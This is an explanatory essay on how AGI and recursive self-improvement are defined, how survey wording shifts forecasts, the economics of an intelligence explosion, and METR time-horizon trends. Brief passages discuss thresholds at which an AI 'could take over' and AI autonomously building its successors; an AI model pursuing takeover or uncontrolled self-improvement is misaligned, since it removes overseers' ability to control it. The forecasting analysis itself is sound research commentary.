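| Competent AGI | Undecided | Strong on many tests, but nobody has fixed the list of tasks |
| Well-educated adult, 100 points | Probably not | It needs full marks for long-term memory |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people | Undecided | It beat people on moves, but only in closed games |
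| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most paid work |
| Transformative AI | Not so far | No change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Undecided | One system has to pass all four tests |
| Metaculus, general | No | It needs a robot that can build the model car |
| SAR and TED-AI | No | In November their inventors still expected them in the future |

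The second verdict is an inference from the harness results. Astra needed either its own notes or a program that preserved its reasoning, the kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues do not count as stored memory. Even with full marks for everything else, Astra would score 90 if it got nothing for storage, and would still fall short.

The definition in OpenAI's charter is the hardest to judge Astra against. Axios describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. This is better evidence that Astra is "highly autonomous" than that it can do "most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical, and if that counts, a model that operates software can't do most of it. If only computer work counts, the question is open, and settling it would take evidence from employers who had tried Astra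 on whole jobs, rather than demonstrations chosen by the seller.

A sceptic and an enthusiast could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. But no row is a plain yes, so the enthusiast would have to resolve some of the undecided cases in Astra's favour.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Well before Astra, people were claiming that AGI had arrived. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs, because generality is the key property and the models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough, because a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong isn't yet general in the sense that matters. In February 2026, a comment in *Nature* again argued that AGI had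 arrived.

Aguilera Briones tested a stylised version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under a definition based purely on task performance but failed under the DeepMind levels, the ten-ability score and the skill-learning definition. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI had replaced workers. The claim is persuasive largely because "well-educated adult" suggests the demanding ten-ability test, but "many tasks" is a much lower standard. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results reflect one person's judgement and predate Astra. Still, it is easy to find public claims that slide from "many" tasks to "all".

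Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has said twice in 2026 that AGI is here. The first time, speaking to the podcaster Lex Fridman, he used a modest standard. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral for a while and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Most people who worry about AGI are thinking of something closer to AI that could build such a company.

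On 6 September, after Astra's launch, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The consultancy Forrester quotes both men in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It thinks Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but it also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he co-wrote the ten-ability definition and then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence.

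Huang sells the chips and Brockman sells the model, so both gain if customers believe them. That is a reason to ask how they define AGI before accepting the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Brockman gave a rough definition earlier in the year. R&D World reported that he told an interviewer OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", and that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though it would remain uneven. By that standard, Astra would have to do dull tasks reliably as well as excel at hard ones. One researcher, Johnson, told Information Age that the public evidence didn't show Astra to be AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it against.

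Some writers avoid the yes-or-no question by dividing AGI into levels. *Keep the Future Human* separates weak AGI, which performs tasks at an average human level, from partial AGI, which does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and full AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself at expert level or better. The paper counts OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as weak AGI. Huang and Marcus might disagree less under this scheme, because Huang's billion-dollar app could meet a definition near the bottom of the scale while Marcus's objections could apply to one near the top.

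### How wording moves the dates

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecasts it produces. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts asked other researchers about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 774 researchers who got that question gave an even chance by 2116.

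The 69-year difference is hard to explain, because full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Slow employers and protective laws can't explain the gap, because respondents were told to think about feasibility rather than adoption. They were also told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

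The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before they gave a date for full automation, the researchers estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. "Task" may also suggest something short and well defined, like a benchmark question, and "occupation" the varied, messier work of a whole day.

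Earlier surveys in the series found the same gap. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers also put full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence, with an even chance only after 122 years. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, a difference of 104 years. A year later they were 2116 and 2047, so the gap had narrowed by about a third. Such a large shift in one year suggests that researchers had no settled view of when the last human jobs would be automated. Still, 2116 represents expert opinion almost as well as 2047 does.

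Sometimes a change of wording describes a different event. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50. A company that promises AI for "most" work and a critic who waits for "all" of it could therefore give dates decades apart while expecting the same future.

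The wording of the answer can mislead too. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that seemed to show experts giving a 23% probability to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that rapid progress wouldn't happen could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to disagree.

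### Whether to drop the term

Because AGI has so many meanings, some researchers want to abandon the term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that the term creates for people choosing what to work on. One is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers believe they share a goal because they use the same word. The paper recommends that the field instead name specific goals and debate whether each is worth pursuing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises a related concern about definitions that begin as neutral measures, including the DeepMind levels. The concern is that a list of abilities worth measuring already contains a view of which abilities are worth having.

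A few months before he helped to define AGI, Hendrycks gave reasons for avoiding the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says that AI abilities arrive so unevenly that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI. A system could endanger national security while still being unable to fold clothes. The paper recommends watching instead for expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research.

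Astra supports their view, because nobody had to decide whether it was AGI before OpenAI took precautions. OpenAI judged that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, the company slowed the release to do more safety testing and restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

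In *Broad Timelines*, Ord defends using the term AGI despite its vagueness by comparing it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers approaching the mountain can't say exactly where the cloud begins, and once they are in the mist they may argue about whether they've reached it, but it still made sense to bring a rope. He concedes that concepts like AGI become less useful as people get close to them, which fits the situation in autumn 2026 fairly well.

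A reader objected that Ord's own threshold has the same defect, because people could dispute for years whether an AI system "could take over", just as they have disputed whether AGI exists. Ord agreed that it was vague, but knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate the deadline for either solving the problem of controlling advanced AI or pausing its development. If forecasters instead predict when 99% of remote jobs will be automated, they can get stuck on the last 1%, which people might keep doing only because the law requires a responsible person. They would also need to forecast how the date of that automation relates to the danger.

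I think he is right about planning, but nobody will ever be able to judge his 2038 forecast right or wrong with much confidence. A forecaster can't earn a reputation from predictions that can't be shown to be wrong. The best compromise is to forecast something checkable and separately estimate how long after it the important changes would come. The AI Futures Project does something like this with its series of milestones.

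The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal, while Ord defends it as a rough marker for planning. A term can be precise enough for that purpose and still be far too loose for a contract, a law or a press release.

### If everyone used one definition

A common definition would remove some of the disagreement over timelines. The dispute over whether AGI arrived in September would be about measurements, and someone could eventually settle it. A forecaster who expects automated AI research in 2027 would no longer seem to contradict one who expects a robot to build the model car in the 2030s.

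Much of the disagreement over timelines would remain even if everyone used the same definition of AGI. Ord compares three forecasters, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who all answered the same question about remote jobs but gave medians that were far apart. Even within the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were about four years apart at the start of 2026. Yoshua Bengio and Marcus both endorsed the ten-ability definition. Bengio has said that human-level AI could be as little as five years away, while Marcus told the Royal Society in October 2025, the month the definition came out, that society was betting a trillion dollars on the premise that AGI is close.

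The best comparison is between TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's question, because they describe nearly the same thing. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The institute's version has to cover every non-physical occupation, but it only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional, a lower standard of skill. Before his November update, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030. The panel's median for the institute's version was 2050, assuming it happens this century. Kokotajlo and the panel expect AI to improve at very different speeds, since differences in wording can't plausibly account for a twenty-year gap.

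## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Kokotajlo's early dates depend on AI taking over the work of improving AI, which is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares it to tracing a family tree. To list your ancestors, you find your parents, then their parents, and so on. In RSI, people ask an AI to create a better AI, then ask the new one to do the same.

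People use "recursive self-improvement" at least as loosely as "AGI". Some use it for a company's programmers fixing bugs in its training code with AI, while others use it only for a machine redesigning itself into a superintelligence within days. Someone can be certain that the first is happening and doubt that the second is possible.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. His argument leaves out a premise, because the new machine is a better designer but starts from a better design, which is harder to improve. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis" that the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in 2010. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability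 to design intelligent systems. If that is false, every machine in the series could be better than the last while the improvements shrank towards nothing. A computer scientist discussing Good's claim on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, thought diminishing returns very plausible because they already occur in chess.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. He pictured a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite itself. In his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he predicted that AI would at some point "go FOOM", meaning that one system would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, and then deliver technology that would take people decades. Today's language models don't fit that picture well. Developers spend months training a new model, and when an AI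 helps them, it writes code and runs experiments for its successor rather than editing itself.

Yudkowsky didn't think all recursive self-improvement would lead to explosive growth. His counterexample in *Recursion, Magic* is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find more improvements. On his simplified assumptions, the second round brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so the total never passes 25%. If each round added more than the one before, the gains would grow without limit.

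EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to recursive self-improvement than a compiler does. It used rules of thumb to design fleets for a war game, and it could also apply its rules for inventing new rules to themselves. It became champion of the game but did not start an intelligence explosion.

### Four uses of the term

Present uses run roughly from weak to strong.

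| What people call RSI | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| AI helps researchers build better AI | Yes, for years |
| AI does most research tasks under human direction | Partly |
| AI builds its successor alone | No company has disclosed it |
| Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips | Probably not yet, on rough estimates |

In its weakest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) includes using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have done this for years. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), list the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among those who call any such feedback RSI, a standard that almost every technology would meet.

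OpenAI's "research intern" belongs between the first and second rows. Some of its tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct it. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, a Korean article on the spread of the term, reports that OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to help train a smaller one called Luna, with some human involvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can only have meant the first row when he wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of RSI, a remark quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

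Anthropic reserves the term for the third row. Its *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote it, elsewhere calls this the "maximalist" version. His "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the labs' productivity, which is closer to the second row. OpenAI adds the words "fully autonomous" when it means the third. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reports in *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026), an article on OpenAI's safety proposals, that the company thinks fully autonomous RSI is not yet possible and should wait until someone can do it safely. So if both companies announce progress on RSI, they may be describing different things.

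In an October 2026 paper for the think tank RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reported that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three milestones in how well AI can do research without people. At "adequacy", AI can just barely keep research going on its own. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, which is close to the AI Futures Project's test for a Superhuman AI Researcher. At "supremacy", research would go faster if the people left. An AI that had only reached adequacy could build its successor alone, but it could take far longer than the company's staff would with its help.

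The fourth row is about speed rather than independence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI alone is enough to make progress accelerate, with no growth in the number of human researchers, the stock of chips or any other outside input. The conditions in the third and fourth rows can each be met without the other. AI systems could build successors without help, but progress could still slow down because each successor was harder to build than the last. Progress could also accelerate by itself while people still chose the goals. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues chose not to use "RSI" as a technical term.

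Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, proposes two new terms in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). "Weak recursion" means that a technology is a key input into making better versions of itself. Railways, for example, carried the equipment for building more railways. "Strong recursion" means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which Ball thinks has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. Earlier in 2026, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he had used "recursive self-improvement" for the automation of AI research in general, so he has narrowed his own usage too.

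Ball's terms are a good answer to people who treat every rise in AI-written code as the start of an explosion. But "weak" has to cover everything short of full independence, so it applies both to a lab where AI does a tenth of the research and to one where it does 99%. The word also sounds reassuring, though Ball thinks weak recursion could soon bring faster progress than anyone has yet seen.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In a seed AI, it is the program, which makes changes to itself. In Claude's case, a company improves a series of models, using staff, chips, data and many running copies of Claude. If the people leave, something else has to judge whether a change is an improvement, and Salvaggio doubts that current models can judge every part of their own design equally well. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker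 until the sound turns to noise, and also describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the questions from unpublished papers but not the papers. The models handled the engineering but kept following approaches that were obviously failing.

Zittrain sees a similar problem with the term "improvement". If people ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", then after a few generations the AIs could be very unlike the original.

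### Singularity, intelligence explosion and takeoff

Some executives speak of a "singularity" instead. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". In July, a few weeks after Musk announced the singularity's arrival, Altman told a podcast that it had already begun. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports these remarks alongside Gary Marcus's complaint that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own claim.

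Marcus's complaint matters because definitions of the singularity differ on when it happens. Vinge described it as the point where people have to discard their old models of the world. The economist William Nordhaus defines it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy now. The Week uses the word for the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, which many people who follow AI news would say they passed some time ago. Hassabis's "foothills" claim can hardly be wrong, because he didn't say how far away the singularity is.

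None of these remarks is evidence that AI has passed the second row of the table. Musk made a clearer prediction in March, when he said that self-improvement without people might be possible by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Nick Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of RSI because current systems don't keep learning, and he compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

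Companies have commercial reasons to keep the term vague. In May, the news site TechCrunch complained that companies were presenting ordinary coding automation as RSI. That month, a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI", after OpenAI used the abbreviation without spelling it out in an essay on its research.

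"Intelligence explosion" usually means a self-sustaining acceleration from AI doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the more extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Philippe Aghion and two other economists distinguish that case from a milder explosion in which growth rates rise without limit but are finite at any given date.

"Takeoff speed" is how fast capabilities, or their effects, grow after some milestone. Yudkowsky's FOOM is near the fast extreme. Under the best-known test, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even in Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

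A timeline and a takeoff speed are separate beliefs, so someone can expect AGI in two years and still expect a slow takeoff. Takeoff speed can also differ between the models and the economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that models could improve quickly while the economy changed slowly, because deployment and adoption are obstacles that more capable models might not remove.

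### When the loop accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Let *L* be the amount of research effort. The rate at which *A* improves is then proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). With human researchers, a company has to keep adding people to keep that rate steady.

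Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the research effort those chips can supply. *L* then rises in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

*A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. In the table, the first doubling takes six months and β stays at 0.5.

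| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 107% |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.0 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

AI does the whole job in all three cases, but progress slows down in one of them. After the first two doublings, the accelerating case is less than two months ahead of the slowing one, a gap much too small to detect with today's measurements.

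If λ is 0.6, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about seven and a half years. Nobody expects that to happen literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord explains that growth can only approach infinity in a finite time if the generation time, meaning the time taken by each trip around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. If building a new generation always takes at least a month, successive generations could still improve by factors of 2, then 4, then 8. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but *A* would still be finite on every date. Ord thinks recent economic models make growth towards infinity look easier than it is.

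### Bottlenecks

Usually AI speeds up only part of the work. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that AI affects, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. The other 20% of the work then takes up 71% of the time. Even infinitely fast AI on the automated tasks would raise the overall speedup only to 5 times. Speeding up 95% of the work tenfold raises it to 6.9 times, so a company in this position gains more from automating further tasks than from making the automated ones faster.

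Part of that last fifth might be waiting for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the number of AI researchers grows and the number of chips doesn't, the researchers will have to wait for computing time unless they can learn as much from fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but their results were inconclusive.

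Other gains run out. If a piece of low-level code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Progress may therefore come in spurts, accelerating only until AI has finished the parts it is good at. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and think agents have so far taken the low-hanging ones. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents and computing power to a problem increases loss and repetition. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments that groups of agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones.

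An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might quickly get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though they allow that a narrow system might discover something more widely useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

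### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers together, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1.

The return to research is λ/β in Jones's model. It is estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is about 1.

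Another is how much capability a given gain in efficiency produces. Epoch AI's data on training runs suggest that models gain about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) each time computing doubles. Applying that figure to efficiency gains assumes that better software helps as much as an equivalent increase in computing.

The last number is how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

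The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped software engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff are also only one part of research, so total research effort rises by less than their productivity does.

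Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts the product between 0.1 and 0.2. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If he used their other two numbers, one ECI point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the 16-point gain would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. A lower return to research could also explain the low product, and Naam stresses that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

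The best objection to both estimates is that the loop is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and early models may have added almost nothing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect has been growing, so their average can't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

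In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa gives a reason to doubt the lowest estimates. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' output. A doubling over 16 points would be a gain of about 4% per point, which is more than Naam's range implies with the other numbers unchanged. Naam could answer that individual output is only part of research effort.

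The result also depends heavily on the return to research. The tripling of software efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of a tenfold gain each year for the whole of training. With that figure, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, which would lower the return. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. For now, it is mainly useful for identifying which numbers are needed to settle the question.

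### What a doubled pace can show

A feedback loop half as strong as an intelligence explosion requires would be enough to double the pace of AI progress. Some readers still took it as a sign that the explosion had begun when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

In this model, if staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times the pace it would have without feedback, where *k* is the product of the three numbers. The same formula applies to Yudkowsky's compiler, where *k* was 0.2 and the final speed was 1.25 times the original. With *k* at 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there, but it would fall if staff and chips stopped growing.

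Feedback would make progress about 2.3 times as fast under Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56, but only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast under Naam's range. If the doubling lasts and AI caused most of it, as METR guesses, Naam's estimate was probably too low, but the loop could still be well short of sustaining itself.

The doubling may not last, though. Suppose new tools raise research effort once, by enough to double the growth rate of software efficiency, and effort then stays level. If β is 0.5, growth returns to its old rate by the time efficiency has quadrupled. If efficiency was tripling each year before the new tools, that takes about eleven months.

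Faster growth in other inputs could also produce a doubling. METR is confident that extra computing for training doesn't explain what it measured at Anthropic. Ball replies that the computing used to run finished models counts too. He points out that Anthropic's AI programmers and experiment designers depend on it, and that every leading company has bought far more of it. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But better AI also attracts the customers and investors who pay for this computing. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop, which runs through the economy and probably works more slowly.

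To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would have to see progress keep accelerating with the same staff and chips. Frontier labs are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips to test this, so researchers have to estimate how much the added staff and chips contributed and subtract that. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on the spending split.

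## The argument for short timelines and the objections to each premise

The usual case for a short timeline is older than METR's report on Anthropic, and it works even if AI never speeds up its own development. It has four premises:

1. Measured AI capabilities are rising exponentially.
2. They will go on rising at something like this rate for several more years.
3. Systems that do well on tests will also do well at the work that matters, above all AI research.
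4. Today's systems lack no important ability that would take a long time to add.

If all four premises are true, AI that can do most intellectual work should arrive within a few years, and sooner if self-improvement compounds. Critics dispute different premises, and some accept more of the argument than their headlines suggest.

### Whether capabilities are rising exponentially

Nobody can forecast how the AI of 2035 will score on benchmarks, because nobody has yet written a benchmark hard enough to challenge it. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that the time horizon avoids this problem by placing models released years apart on a single scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to compare AI systems directly with human workers, and METR has kept extending the series.

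| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Lee (2026) gives the first four figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last figure second-hand from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

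The table supports that doubling time. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, which means it doubled every 6.3 months. Over the next 21 months, from o1 to Astra, it grew 60-fold if a working week is 40 hours, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. METR can measure a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails a good share of the tasks, and the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By then models were starting to solve the hardest of them. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A larger task set, introduced in January, helped only briefly. In May, Claude Mythos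 Preview reached about 16 hours, close to the top of the range that set could measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. The longer tasks raise the maximum time horizon the test can measure, but it is harder to find experts who will do them while being timed. A time horizon of "a working week" therefore relies more on estimates of how long people take than "four minutes" did.

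The human completion times were a weak point from the start. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. To test how much this matters, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including the failed human attempts that METR had left out raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

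An error that affects all models equally hardly changes a forecast. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it shifts every future date by about four months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for instance, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster than the published trend.

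Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount, as one more degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, we can't say how fast capability is growing. Benchmarks can rank models, but a small gain in score could mean a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The time horizon has a natural unit, but nobody knows whether going from 16 hours to 32 is as big an improvement as going from one minute to two. The same models' progress looks exponential in hours but much closer to linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, equates each doubling of the 80% horizon with about five ECI points.

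Lewis is right that "AI is getting exponentially smarter" has no clear meaning. But a forecaster only needs to know roughly when models will complete month-long tasks on METR's tests, and whether AI that can do so could also take over real research.

### How long the growth can last

Starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, the trend leads to these dates:

| Doubling time | Tasks that take a working month | Tasks that take a working year |
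|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | spring 2027 | mid 2028 |
| 7 months | late 2027 | end of 2029 |

The slower rate is METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* made a good argument early in 2026 that growth will return to this rate. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies could expand it very quickly because they had started with so little. If a company uses 1% of its training computing for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount tenfold while raising its total by only 9%. If it already uses half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much computing in total. After that point, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the company's whole supply of chips.

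The post gave 2026 or 2027 as the most likely time for the slowdown. METR's figures had not shown one by November 2026.

Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a related reason. He thinks much of the recent gain came from inference scaling, which means letting models reason for longer before they answer. A company pays to train a model once, but pays for the reasoning every time somebody uses the model. If the next improvement takes ten times as much reasoning, each answer costs about ten times as much, and at some point a human expert is cheaper. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes how much of the progress inference scaling explains.

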